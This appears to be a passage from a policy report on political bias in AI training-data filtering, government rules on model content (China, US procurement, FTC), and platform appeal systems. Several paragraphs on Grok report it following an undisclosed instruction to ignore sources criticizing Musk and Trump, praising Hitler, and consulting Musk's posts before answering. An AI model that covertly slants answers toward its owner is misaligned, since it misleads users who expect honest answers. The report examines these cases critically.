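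The Hamilton 68 dashboard is the best-known case of this confusion. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, a project of the German Marshall Fund, launched it in 2017 to display the content that about 600 Twitter accounts "linked to Russian influence" were promoting. The Alliance kept the list of accounts secret. Journalists often described the accounts as Russian bots and wrote stories about the American political causes they supported.

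Twitter employees worked out the list from the company's own data. Yoel Roth, who later ran Twitter's trust and safety team, complained internally that the dashboard falsely accused legitimate right-leaning users of being Russian bots. The journalist Matt Taibbi published Roth's emails in January 2023 and reported that only 36 of the 644 accounts on the list had been registered in Russia. That number proves less than Taibbi suggests, since Russian operators hide their location. Roth's assessment is stronger evidence, because Twitter had account records that the dashboard's creators lacked.

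The Alliance replied that it had never called all the accounts bots or Russian, and that it had tried to correct journalists who did. This is largely true. The Alliance stated in its published method that the list included users who amplified Russian themes, perhaps without knowing it. But that means it chose some people partly for what they said. They couldn't object, because it kept the list secret. The list may have had some value as a rough gauge of which Russian themes were spreading, but a lab that used it as a blocklist of fake accounts would have removed posts by real conservatives from its training data.

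### Unequal behavior and unequal error

When fakes are rare, most of what a filter removes can be genuine, and one political side may lose more of it than the other. In an invented example, a lab has 1,000,000 comments about wind farms, of which 2 percent are planted, and its detector is right 95 percent of the time on each kind:

- Planted comments removed: 20,000 × 0.95 = 19,000
- Genuine comments removed: 980,000 × 0.05 = 49,000

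Now suppose that half the genuine comments oppose wind farms and half support them, which makes 490,000 on each side. If the false positive rate is 8 percent for opponents and 4 percent for supporters, the losses are no longer equal:

- Genuine comments lost by opponents: 490,000 × 0.08 = 39,200
- Genuine comments lost by supporters: 490,000 × 0.04 = 19,600

A critic who sees only the total number of removals can't detect this. The table compares two versions of the example. In the first, the contractor planted all 20,000 fakes on the opponents' side and the detector's error rate is 5 percent for everyone. In the second, each side has 10,000 fakes, but the detector makes twice as many mistakes about opponents.

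| | Opponents: planted + genuine removed | Supporters: planted + genuine removed | Ratio of totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal behavior | 19,000 + 24,500 = 43,500 | 0 + 24,500 = 24,500 | 1.8 |
| Unequal error | 9,500 + 39,200 = 48,700 | 9,500 + 19,600 = 29,100 | 1.7 |

Unequal behavior and unequal error skew the totals to almost the same degree. But under unequal error, the farmer who opposes the wind farm is twice as likely to have his comment removed as a neighbor who supports it, while under unequal behavior he is no more likely to.

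Supporters could still complain in the first case, because all 24,500 of their removed comments were genuine, compared with 56 percent of the opponents'. There were no fakes on the supporters' side, so any comment removed from it had to be genuine. That is a reason to reduce errors overall, but it doesn't mean the filter treats supporters worse. A real person cares about the chance that his own comment will be removed, so a lab should compare false positive rates between the two sides, using comments whose authors it has verified. Gmail's critics can't make that comparison, because whether an email is spam depends on what the recipient wants.

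When one side posts more fakes, a filter can also make more mistakes about that side's sincere comments. A detector trained on the contractor's fakes will partly learn his argument, so its false positive rate will rise for people who sincerely oppose wind farms. The lab can truthfully say that it removed more comments from opponents because their side had more fakes. That explains the removal of the 19,000 planted comments, but not of any extra comments the farmer and his neighbors lose because they agree with the contractor.

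## Owners and governments that specify political content

A filter can lean against one political side unintentionally, but some owners and governments intend to change what models learn or say about politics. They don't claim that the text they object to is fake. Elon Musk wants to correct what he considers errors in his chatbot's training text. China bars training text that violates its rules on online content. The US government sets conditions on the models it buys, and its consumer protection agency has proposed treating some hidden political slant as deception.

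### Musk's plan to rewrite the corpus

On June 20, 2025, Musk posted that his company xAI would use the next version of its chatbot, Grok, to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors". xAI would then retrain Grok on the rewritten text (Ngo, 2025, *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok*).

Musk's reason was that the existing corpus is slanted. The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge* reports his complaints that Grok was "parroting legacy media" and that models trained on uncorrected data contain "far too much garbage". He had earlier said that other AI models suffered from an ideological "mind virus". Business Today's *Too much garbage* (2025) adds that he asked X users to send in "divisive facts" for training, meaning claims that are politically incorrect but, in his view, true.

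He has a point about the slant. Ceron and colleagues found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in every corpus they examined, though they didn't examine Grok's. But leaning left doesn't make a document wrong, and deleting errors wouldn't necessarily change the balance.

Rewriting also goes further than filtering. A filter can only keep or remove the farmer's post about the wind farm, but a rewriting program could change what it says about the wells. Other developers who use models to rephrase web pages usually try to preserve the meaning. If Grok corrected everything, the next model would learn from text that seemed to come from millions of people but followed one program's judgment wherever they had disagreed. The contractor's forty sites also make one source look like many, although Musk, unlike the contractor, announced his plan publicly.

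It's also unclear how Grok would recognize the errors, since it learned from the same text that Musk calls garbage. It can check a sum or compare a date across sources, but those checks can't settle whether sanctions on Russia work or how much immigration a country should allow. Somebody at xAI would have to give it a standard for those questions.

xAI doesn't appear to have published a rewritten corpus or named a model that learned from one. The nearest thing the public can read is Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that xAI launched on October 27, 2025, with about 885,000 articles. Grok writes or checks the articles. Readers can suggest changes but can't make them, as they can on Wikipedia. Many of the first articles were close copies of Wikipedia's and carried a notice crediting it.

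Harold Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis of Cornell Tech compared the two encyclopedias within weeks of the launch. They found that Grokipedia more often cited sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable. It cited Stormfront, a neo-Nazi forum, 42 times, which is hard to defend even if, as Musk would argue, those editors are part of the problem. Forty-two citations are very few for a site of that size, so they are stronger evidence of careless sourcing than of the articles' general slant.

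Grokipedia is authentic speech because xAI publishes it under its own name. A lab might still drop it as unreliable or machine-written, but the lab would need to apply the same standard to other sites.

### What changed in Grok's answers

The New York Times asked successive versions of Grok 41 political questions from a survey by the research organization NORC. By July 11, 2025, the answers to more than half had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. So xAI could shift Grok's politics, but not very precisely.

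The changes came within three weeks of Musk's announcement, almost certainly too soon for a rewritten corpus to have caused them. xAI was editing the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives at the start of each conversation. In early July, xAI told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was praising Hitler on X and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologized and removed the instruction. When Grok 4 came out that month, the programmer Simon Willison and others found it searching for Musk's posts before answering contentious questions.

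That July, Promptfoo, a company that makes tools for testing AI systems, used 2,500 political statements to compare Grok 4 with its competitors. It placed Grok to the right of the others but still left of center. AI models graded the answers, so the exact position means little, and a single test can't show whether Grok's politics changed over time.

Musk announced his corpus plan, but xAI didn't announce every change to Grok. In February 2025 an employee changed the system prompt so that Grok would ignore sources that described Musk or Donald Trump as spreading misinformation. xAI confirmed the change and called it unauthorized, according to The Decoder. In May another unauthorized change made Grok bring up violence against white South Africans in unrelated conversations, and xAI then began publishing its prompts.

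That was an improvement, since anyone can read a page of instructions and argue about it. A rewritten corpus would be far harder to check, because for each of billions of documents critics would need the original text, the new text and some record of why Grok changed each claim.

### China's rules for training data

In China the state decides which political content is acceptable. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, which the Cyberspace Administration and six other agencies issued in July 2023, apply to anyone who offers such a service to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and work to make their training data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. The measures exempt companies that develop models without offering them to the Chinese public.

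*Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a technical document from February 2024, turns these duties into numbers. A company has to go through several checks:

1. Before collecting text from a source, it assesses the source. If more than 5 percent of the content is unlawful or harmful, it may not collect from there.
2. After collecting the text, it checks again and applies the same limit.
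3. It uses keywords, classifiers and human reviewers to remove forbidden items from the sources that passed.
4. Reviewers read at least 4,000 random items from the finished corpus, and at least 96 percent must be acceptable. Software also checks at least a tenth of the corpus, where the pass mark is 98 percent.

The category of unlawful or harmful content comes from a 2019 regulation on online material, which lists 11 kinds of illegal content and nine kinds of harmful content. The illegal kinds include terrorism, pornography and defamation, which many countries restrict, but also subverting state power, undermining national unity, damaging the nation's honor and denying the deeds of its heroes and martyrs. The harmful kinds include exaggerated headlines, gossip about scandals and "improper" comments on disasters. Both lists count toward the same 5 percent, which can therefore include essays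 in favor of Taiwan's independence as well as gossip columns.

If a forum has 10,000 posts, most of them about cooking, and 600 criticize the Communist Party in ways the rules forbid, the forbidden share is 6 percent. That is over the threshold, so the company can't use any of the forum, including the 9,400 harmless posts. If only 400 posts were forbidden, the company could delete them and use the rest. The criticism disappears in both cases. A company in a hurry might well avoid any site where people argue about politics, because counting is expensive and a mistake is risky.

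None of these checks depends on who wrote the text. An eyewitness who describes the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings accurately and under her own name is likely to fail them. A commercial newspaper that prints a government script as its own reporting will probably pass. So the rules can remove authentic speech and keep inauthentic speech even when they are applied correctly.

The 2024 document also covers the finished model, which must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions. But it may refuse no more than 5 percent of a second set, which includes questions about China's political system and history. The model therefore has to give acceptable answers to political questions, and a company can't comply by making it avoid politics altogether.

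The current national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on November 1, 2025, and keeps the same general approach. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, but in practice a company has little choice about following it. A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the regulator, and the standard describes what it takes to pass. Regulators can also require a company to explain the sources, size and types of its training data, but the public cannot.

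### Conditions for selling to the US government

President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, issued on July 23, 2025, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to put "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" first and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be nonpartisan tools. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

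The complaint behind the order has some basis. In February 2024, users asked Google's Gemini for historical pictures and it drew racially diverse Nazi soldiers and American founding fathers, which was factually wrong whatever one's politics.

But the order singles out one ideology, diversity, equity and inclusion, and doesn't name any right-wing ideology. It lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts of diversity, equity and inclusion. Social scientists study both, and they disagree about how much each explains. A developer who wants to keep federal customers might reasonably play down that research, but doing so would not be neutral.

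*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a December 11 memo from the Office of Management and Budget, explains how agencies should apply the principles. It mostly requires paperwork. A vendor must supply its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way for them to report answers that violate the principles. An agency can ask for more, such as the system prompt or the results of bias tests, but the memo discourages agencies from demanding the model's weights (the numbers it has learned).

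Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* lists some exemptions, including models under free, open-source licenses and models that a contractor uses only incidentally for its own administration. Other policies cover national security systems. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their procedures. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles*, the memo lapses on December 11, 2027, unless OMB's director intervenes.

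Hickok (2026) criticizes the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for scrutinizing existing contracts too little. This weak oversight is a serious flaw if the aim is to find biased models, but it also gives officials less room to dictate particular answers. Officials dictating answers may be the greater danger when the order is this vague about what neutrality means.

The conditions apply only to sales to the government. A vendor that refuses them can still sell the same model to everyone else. But few companies will want to maintain separate versions, so a condition on federal contracts could also affect what other customers get.

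### The FTC's theory of deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has proposed a policy that would also affect private customers. The agency voted 2–0 to seek comments on its draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (FTC, 2026), which appeared in the Federal Register on July 7. The comment period closed on July 31, and no final version appears to have followed.

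A final policy statement would tell companies how the FTC intends to apply Section 5 of the FTC Act, which already prohibits deceptive business practices. It would not be a new law. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *CTRL + ALT + DECEIVE* (2026) describes policy statements as the least binding of the FTC's tools.

Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains the theory. AI companies tell customers, openly or by implication, that their systems try to do what users ask, so customers expect truthful answers within the limits of the technology. A company that secretly trains its model toward some other objective misleads them. The FTC's example is a developer that distorts factual answers to correct what it believes are "historical injustices". Ordinary mistakes don't count as misleading customers, but misstating how often the model makes them could.

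A company can avoid liability by disclosing its aims prominently. A sentence buried in the terms of service won't correct the impression left by its advertising. In principle, somebody could therefore sell an openly socialist or Christian chatbot.

The offense is therefore concealment, which makes the proposal much closer to a test for inauthentic speech than China's rules are. But to prove distortion, the FTC would usually need some idea of what an undistorted answer looks like. It might not need one in a case like Grok's in February 2025, where the model had a written instruction to ignore certain sources. Distortion by a training filter would be harder to prove. Suppose a lab tries to remove the contractor's articles and its classifier also removes writing by many sincere opponents of wind farms. The model's answers would be the same whether the lab made an honest mistake or was secretly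 trying to promote wind power. Arnold & Porter warn that any perceived bias could prompt an FTC inquiry.

The proposal also targets state governments. In a December 2025 order, Trump had told the FTC to address state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs". The agency's main example is Colorado's AI law, which could make companies liable for discriminatory outcomes. The FTC says that obeying a state law does not excuse an undisclosed distortion, and that federal law overrides any state law that requires one.

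In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center objects that the FTC treats any effort to remove bias as a loss of accuracy. This seems to overstate the proposal, which targets undisclosed changes, but the group is right that correcting a bias can make a system more accurate. If a hiring program underrates qualified women because its training records come from managers who underrated them, adjusting the scores makes them more accurate.

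### Objections from left and right

The FTC received more than 300 comments, most of them critical, according to CyberScoop's *The FTC wants to regulate AI for ideological bias*. Much of the criticism came from groups that usually favor Republican policy or free markets. Three writers at the libertarian Cato Institute objected to judging a model's accuracy like the medical claims for a dietary supplement, calling it "an absurd comparison." The International Center for Law and Economics complained that the statement offers little practical guidance and could reach protected speech. Two writers at the R Street Institute doubted that the FTC could prove deception, because most chatbots already carry warnings about their answers.

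Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *The Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) raises the more basic problem that "accuracy" has no clear meaning for a whole model. A tester can count right answers on a fixed list of factual questions, but no such count covers everything people ask a chatbot to do. When a chatbot summarizes a debate about abortion, for example, which arguments it includes matters more than whether each sentence is true.

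The America First Legal Foundation, a conservative group founded by the Trump adviser Stephen Miller, wanted the FTC to adopt the proposal "in full". It argued that OpenAI and Anthropic present liberal values as neutral truth, and that a reasonable customer wouldn't expect this from the companies' advertising. The evidence on political lean gives this argument some support, but training data can produce a lean that no one at the company intended, and the FTC's theory concerns deliberate steering. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Michael Lawler, a Republican, asked the agency to make clear that companies could still prevent discrimination.

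CyberScoop also notes that Anthropic appears more than half a dozen times in the proposal's footnotes, often as an example of ideological bias, while the document doesn't discuss Musk's changes to Grok. Grok appears in one footnote, which cites an advertisement for it as a "truth-seeking AI companion". The FTC could answer that Musk has been unusually open about wanting to change Grok's politics, but nobody had disclosed the February 2025 instruction, which protected the company's owner and the president. That instruction would have been a better example than a hypothetical developer worried about historical injustices.

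In *Chilling Political Dissent*, the legal scholar Clay Calvert (2026) argues that the FTC is worried about the wrong problem. He calls the FTC's premise speculative and repeats Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's observation that all but one of the agency's examples are hypothetical. The exception is a conventional case about misleading claims that an AI tool could replace humans. Calvert contrasts the premise with the Oversight Board's test, in which models refused requests to criticize a government more often when that government punishes criticism, including 45 percent of requests about China.

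Calvert is right that the Board has data and the FTC mostly doesn't. But a regulator may reasonably warn companies before anyone has broken a rule, so the FTC's reliance on hypothetical examples isn't a decisive objection. The Board's data also don't show deliberate censorship, since the cause of the refusals is unknown. Those refusals would be a good place for the FTC to start if it wants to know whether American chatbots serve objectives their users never asked for.

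### The dispute with NewsGuard

The FTC has also targeted NewsGuard, whose ratings of news sites an AI lab might use as a blocklist. Under NewsGuard's long-standing criteria, a site can earn up to 100 points, including 22 for not repeatedly publishing false content but only 17.5 for disclosing who owns it, runs it and writes for it. A newspaper with a named owner and real reporters can therefore score badly, so a low score isn't evidence that a site is fake.

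In November 2024 Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, accused NewsGuard of leading advertising boycotts to censor conservative media. On May 20, 2025, with Ferguson as chairman, the agency demanded records about NewsGuard's ratings, methods and employees going back to 2018. U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* reports that the company handed over more than 41,000 pages before asking the FTC in January 2026 to cancel the demand. NewsGuard sued in February. Its complaint (NewsGuard, 2026) quotes Ferguson on the agency's "coercive power" and argues that the government may not use such power to correct what it regards as bias in private speech.

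Ferguson, in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, says the investigation is into whether anyone colluded to keep advertising away from publishers. A competition regulator could legitimately investigate collusion among competing advertising firms even if every rating were fair. But publishing a low opinion of a website isn't collusion, and Ferguson's earlier statements make it hard to believe that politics played no part.

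The FTC's settlements with NewsGuard's potential customers may matter more than the demand for records. In September 2025 the FTC approved a merger of the advertising companies Omnicom and Interpublic, on condition that the combined firm not withhold advertising from publishers because of their political viewpoint unless a client expressly asked. In April 2026 three other advertising companies, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis, accepted similar terms. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, the April terms also bar the three companies from steering clients' money according to "viewpoints as to the veracity of news reporting" unless the client asks.

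The FTC then dropped its demand for NewsGuard's records, telling the court that the settlement had made them unnecessary. NewsGuard replied that the settlement had made things worse by discouraging more agencies from buying its ratings. Judge Dabney Friedrich refused to block the FTC's actions because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm, which left open whether the FTC had punished the company for its speech. NewsGuard appealed, and in June it argued that the investigation restricted its speech by imposing financial costs, according to MLex's *NewsGuard tells US appeals court FTC seeks to restrict speech through probe* (2026). Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that the appeals judges questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about the harm. The judges don't appear to have ruled yet.

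In April the FTC called the truth of news reports a matter of "viewpoint", and in July it proposed to police the accuracy of chatbots. These positions seem inconsistent but can be reconciled, because in both the FTC wants the customer to choose and objects when an intermediary substitutes its own preferences. An advertiser can still request NewsGuard's ratings, just as a user can still ask a chatbot for a progressive answer. But under the settlements, the advertising companies can use judgments about publishers' accuracy only when an advertiser asks for them, even if the judgments aren't political. None of the settlements binds an AI lab, but a lab that was considering licensing the ratings will have noticed what happened to the advertising companies.

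### Who decides and who can object

| | Who decides | What text or answers must satisfy | What the developer must disclose | Who can contest it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's corpus plan | Musk and xAI | What Grok and xAI judge to be correct | Nothing under the plan itself | Users can complain or leave |
| China's rules | State regulators | Content rules and "core socialist values" | Details of training data, to regulators | Providers, in principle, through official channels |
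| US procurement | The president, OMB and purchasing agencies | "Truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" | Documentation, to the agency | Vendors can dispute a contract or not bid |
| FTC proposal | The FTC, subject to the courts | What the company led users to expect | Objectives that users wouldn't expect | Anyone could comment; companies could fight a case in court |

These cases differ in how much choice they leave others. Musk is setting the direction of his own product, much as a newspaper owner chooses an editorial line, and people who dislike it can use other chatbots. The US government's contract terms have more influence because it is a very large customer, but a company can turn them down and stay in business. In China, a company that rejects the rules can't lawfully offer its model to the public. China's rules also apply directly to training text, while the American measures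 mostly concern a model's output and what its maker discloses.

The FTC's proposal falls between a contract term and a censorship rule. It would let a company keep any political slant it was willing to advertise, and the agency would have to prove its case if the company went to court. But an investigation can be expensive even if it never reaches a judge, as NewsGuard found when it had to hand over 41,000 pages of documents. Officials pressured social media companies in 2021 without passing any law, and a vague policy statement would give later officials at the FTC a more formal way to do the same.

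Competition doesn't help everyone affected by Musk's choice, either. A user can switch to another chatbot, but the farmer can't withdraw his post from a corpus that Grok has rewritten, and he would probably never learn that his argument about the wells had changed. The other three arrangements wouldn't help him. China's regulators and American purchasing agencies deal with the companies that make the models, and the FTC's theory covers the people who use a model, not the people whose writing it was trained on.

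## Appeals and transparency reports on platforms

Social media companies let people appeal the removal of their writing, and they publish transparency reports that let outsiders examine many decisions together. AI labs offer very little of either for training data. Labs could adopt transparency reports fairly easily, but appeals would be much harder.

### A removed post under EU law

The EU gives users some of the strongest rights to challenge a removal. Suppose the farmer lives in Ireland and posts his argument about the wells on Facebook. The contractor's fake accounts copy it, and Facebook discovers the network and removes every copy along with the original.

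Under Article 17 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), Facebook must tell the farmer about the removal and give specific reasons. The notice must include the facts behind the decision, the law or platform rule he supposedly broke, whether the company used automated tools, and how he can object. The same duty applies when a platform suspends an account or shows a post to fewer people. It doesn't apply when the platform has no contact details for the user, or when the post is "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which mostly means spam. A fake network that argues about wind farms probably isn't commercial in this sense, so even the contractor may have a right to reasons.

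Article 20 gives the farmer at least six months to complain to Facebook, free of charge. Software can't decide the complaint alone, and Facebook has to reverse its decision promptly if he shows it was wrong. He could point out, for instance, that his post is older than the copies.

Under Article 21 the farmer can also take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. Facebook pays most of the cost. The body can't force Facebook to restore the post, but Facebook must deal with the body in good faith, and he can still go to court.

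One of these bodies is Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, which covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller platforms. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) counts more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, of which about 12,400 were eligible. The centre issued more than 10,200 decisions, which took 65 days on average. It could see the disputed content in nearly 3,000 of these, and it disagreed with the platform in 59 percent of those cases.

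| Type of dispute | Decisions after seeing the content | Platform overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Removed posts | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Reported posts that the platform left up | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Suspended accounts | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

In the other 7,378 decisions the platform didn't supply the content, so the centre ruled for the user by default. Counting those rulings would raise the users' success rate to 88 percent, but that figure would mostly measure how often platforms fail to supply the content. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2025) had reported a rate of more than three-quarters, probably because it included default rulings.

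Users who win don't always get their posts back. Meta did restore a Czech photographer's artistic nude, which Facebook had removed although he had blurred it as the rules required. He submitted a dispute in December 2025 and got the photo back in March, after the centre ruled for him. But RTÉ reported that by the end of August 2025 Meta had implemented only about half of the decisions to which it had responded. The centre also sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on hate speech disputes brought by three civil society groups, and it knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out.

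The procedure works worst for suspended accounts. Meta supplied content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible account disputes. Even if Meta cooperated fully, the procedure might not help someone whom Facebook had mistaken for part of a fake network. The centre asks for the last post that supposedly broke the rules, but the evidence of a fake network is mostly in login records and links between accounts.

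### Who appeals

A reversal rate of 52 percent doesn't mean that platforms are wrong about half the posts they remove. People are more likely to appeal if they think they are right, know the procedure exists and care about the post. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a platform removes 1,000,000 posts and 1 percent of the removals are mistakes. One in five people with a good case appeals, but only one in 500 of the others does:

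- Appeals against mistaken removals: 10,000 × 0.20 = 2,000
- Appeals against correct removals: 990,000 × 0.002 = 1,980

A perfect reviewer would overturn 2,000 of these 3,980 decisions, or 50 percent, although the platform had been right 99 percent of the time.

The success rate also depends on what counts as an appeal. Automattic's *Appeals by Reporters*, which covers appeals by people who had reported posts on Tumblr, lists 153. The company granted one, rejected eight and classified 144 as invalid, mostly because they didn't contest an earlier decision. The success rate is therefore 1 percent of all appeals, or 11 percent of valid ones.

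Appeals can also miss the worst mistakes. A dissident who writes under a pen name may accept losing a post rather than draw attention to herself, while a professional who runs fake accounts can file a persuasive appeal for every account he loses. To estimate its error rate, a platform or a lab has to check a random sample of what it removed, including removals that nobody appealed.

### Meta's Oversight Board

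Users worldwide can also appeal to the Oversight Board, which Facebook announced in 2018. Meta pays for the Board through a trust and can't take the money back. In 2024, Meta added $30 million, enough to fund the Board through 2027.

The Oversight Board's bylaws (2025) require a user to exhaust Meta's own appeals first. If the decision is eligible, Meta issues a reference number, and the user has 15 days to submit the case. Meta's *How to appeal to the Oversight Board* (2024) says users can explain why they posted the content and how Meta got the decision wrong. A committee of Board members chooses which cases to hear. If the committee chose the farmer's case and the Board ruled for him, Meta would have to restore his post within seven days, unless doing so would break the law. Meta would also look for identical posts in a similar context.

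The farmer's chances of being heard would be tiny. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report*, the latest with full caseload figures, counts 558,235 appeals and 65 decisions, or one decision for about every 8,600 appeals. It gives no overall reversal rate. In 31 of the 65 decisions, Meta had already admitted its mistake and reversed itself before the Board ruled. A reversal rate would be a poor measure of Meta's accuracy, because the Board picks cases because they are important or raise hard questions.

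The Board has probably had more effect by changing rules than by restoring posts, because a rule change also reaches many people who never appealed. Meta's old rule barred users from applying the Arabic word "shaheed" (roughly "martyr") to people the company had designated as dangerous, and Meta removed more content for that word than for any other. The Board recommended a narrower rule, and Meta adopted one. The daily number of posts that contained the word and had more than 50,000 views then rose by 19.5 percent, though the wars in the Middle East could explain some of that increase.

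The Oversight Board's recommendations aren't binding. The Board counts 74 percent of its 317 recommendations as implemented, in progress or describing something Meta says it already does. Published evidence shows that Meta has fully implemented 60 and partly implemented another 47. One improvement, according to Turner (2026) in Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, is that the company's notices now give users more specific reasons when it removes content after a government reports it as illegal.

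The Board's critics disagree about how much such a body can add to a company's legitimacy. In *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, Douek (2024) credits the Board with meaningful independence and with exposing how Meta makes decisions, but doubts that this makes the company's power over speech legitimate. An AI lab that set up a similar board would face the same doubt, because it would still write the rules and choose which decisions the board could review.

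### Appealing the removal of a fake network

In practice, users can't appeal to the Oversight Board when Meta removes them for coordinated inauthentic behavior. The Board's bylaws don't appear to exclude such cases explicitly, but other limits have nearly the same effect.

Users can appeal only decisions about individual posts, photos, videos and comments. Meta removes fake networks by taking down accounts, Pages and groups, and the Oversight Board's bylaws say users will be able to appeal those removals "in the future". Douek (2020) complained in *Facebook's Oversight Board Bylaws* that this promise had no date, and the June 2025 version still doesn't give one.

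A user also needs an active Facebook or Instagram account to appeal. Just Security's *Facebook Bylaws for Takedown Oversight Board* described this early on as a sign that the Board would not soon hear appeals over suspended accounts. And the Board can't review spam, a term Meta uses very broadly. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* describes spam as including the use of multiple accounts to spread deceptive content. Meta could therefore classify much of what a fake network posts as spam and keep it away from the Board.

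Meta can refer cases to the Oversight Board that users can't bring themselves, and it has begun to do so for banned accounts. In the first such case, *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), the Board agreed with Meta's decision to ban an Instagram user who had threatened a journalist, but criticized Meta's procedures. More than 750 people had sent comments, many complaining that Meta had banned them without an explanation or a working appeal. The Board replied that its charter and bylaws give it no authority to hear such complaints. It recommended that companies give detailed reasons, disclose any role governments or automation played, and have people review difficult appeals.

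The Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) announces a case about another ban that Meta referred to the Board. The banned account's profile picture showed Romanian fascist leaders. Neither case involves a fake network. An Arizona teenager who lost a real account in the Rally Forge removals would still depend on Meta to refer its decision to the Board.

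Outsiders without access to Meta's records can only guess why it removed content. In October 2026, the co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) issued a statement about Meta's handling of the Instagram account of "No Kings", a protest movement against President Trump. In *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement*, Combs (2026) reported that Meta blamed technical glitches while critics alleged suppression. Glitches are common, but Meta could also use them as an excuse.

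### What outsiders can check

The Santa Clara Principles are the best-known statement of what platforms should do when they remove content. Civil society groups and academics drew them up in 2018, asking companies to publish the number of posts and accounts they remove, notify each affected user, and offer an appeal to someone who wasn't involved in the original decision. A 2021 revision added requests for information about successful appeals, automated tools and the role of governments. Twelve major companies, including Facebook, Google and Twitter, endorsed the principles, but nobody could enforce them. The Digital Services Act has since made similar duties law in the EU.

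Published totals can show a sudden rise in removals or an unusually high number of demands from one country, but they can't settle an argument about political bias, as the dispute over Gmail's spam filter showed.

Meta's reports on coordinated inauthentic behavior cover far fewer decisions, but in more detail. For each network, Meta typically gives the number of accounts and Pages, the country of origin, the audience, some sample posts and sometimes the organization responsible. By the end of 2022 it had removed more than 200 such networks. One report that year linked a network to people associated with the US military, which is decent evidence that Meta doesn't expose only America's rivals. But the public sees only the samples Meta selects. Meta has sometimes shared more with chosen researchers, as it did with Stanford after the Rally Forge removals.

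Twitter went further in October 2018, when it began letting anyone download the posts of accounts it had removed and attributed to state-backed operations. By December 2021 the archive contained more than 200 million tweets from operations in 17 countries. Researchers could look for shared links, copied text and suspicious posting times, and for real people Twitter had included by mistake. To protect such people, Twitter scrambled the names of smaller accounts in the public files and gave the full versions to researchers who applied.

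Platforms can mistake real people for inauthentic accounts. In 2017 Twitter gave Congress a list of 2,752 accounts that it had tied to the Internet Research Agency. Congress published the list, which allowed the news site Motherboard to discover that it included an ordinary American. Hamilton 68 kept its list secret, so the conservatives on it could not have their inclusion checked in this way.

Researchers could use the archive to test whether accounts behaved like a network, but it left out internet addresses, phone numbers and other private records, so they usually had to rely on Twitter's judgment about which government ran the network.

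Twitter ended the public releases in December 2021. It planned instead to give vetted researchers data on a wider range of its decisions, but that program stalled after Musk bought the company in October 2022 and laid off much of its staff. In 2023 the company ended the free data access that many academics had relied on.

In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers used to follow public posts. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, is open only to approved applicants. The Oversight Board asked Meta to admit CrowdTangle's former users within three weeks and to survey researchers on whether they could continue their work with the new tool. In its latest update, Meta declines to share a list of CrowdTangle's users, citing privacy, and reports no survey results, but marks both recommendations "complete". It also marks as complete a request for figures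 on restricted accounts by country, which it now publishes for EU members, where the law requires such reports.

Fewer outside researchers now examine the platforms, too. The Stanford Internet Observatory lost most of its staff in 2024, after lawsuits and congressional investigations cost the university a lot of money. A new owner, a tighter budget or a hostile government can quickly end voluntary transparency.

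An archive like Twitter's would work fairly well for training data. A lab that filters Common Crawl wouldn't have to republish the text it removed, because anyone could find it from a list of addresses and crawl dates. But no law currently requires such a list.

### What AI developers have to disclose

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission issued a template for these summaries in July 2025. It applies to models released since August 2, 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. A developer names its main public datasets, describes its other sources in general terms, and lists the websites from which its own crawlers collected the most text. For most companies, this means the top 10 percent of domains.

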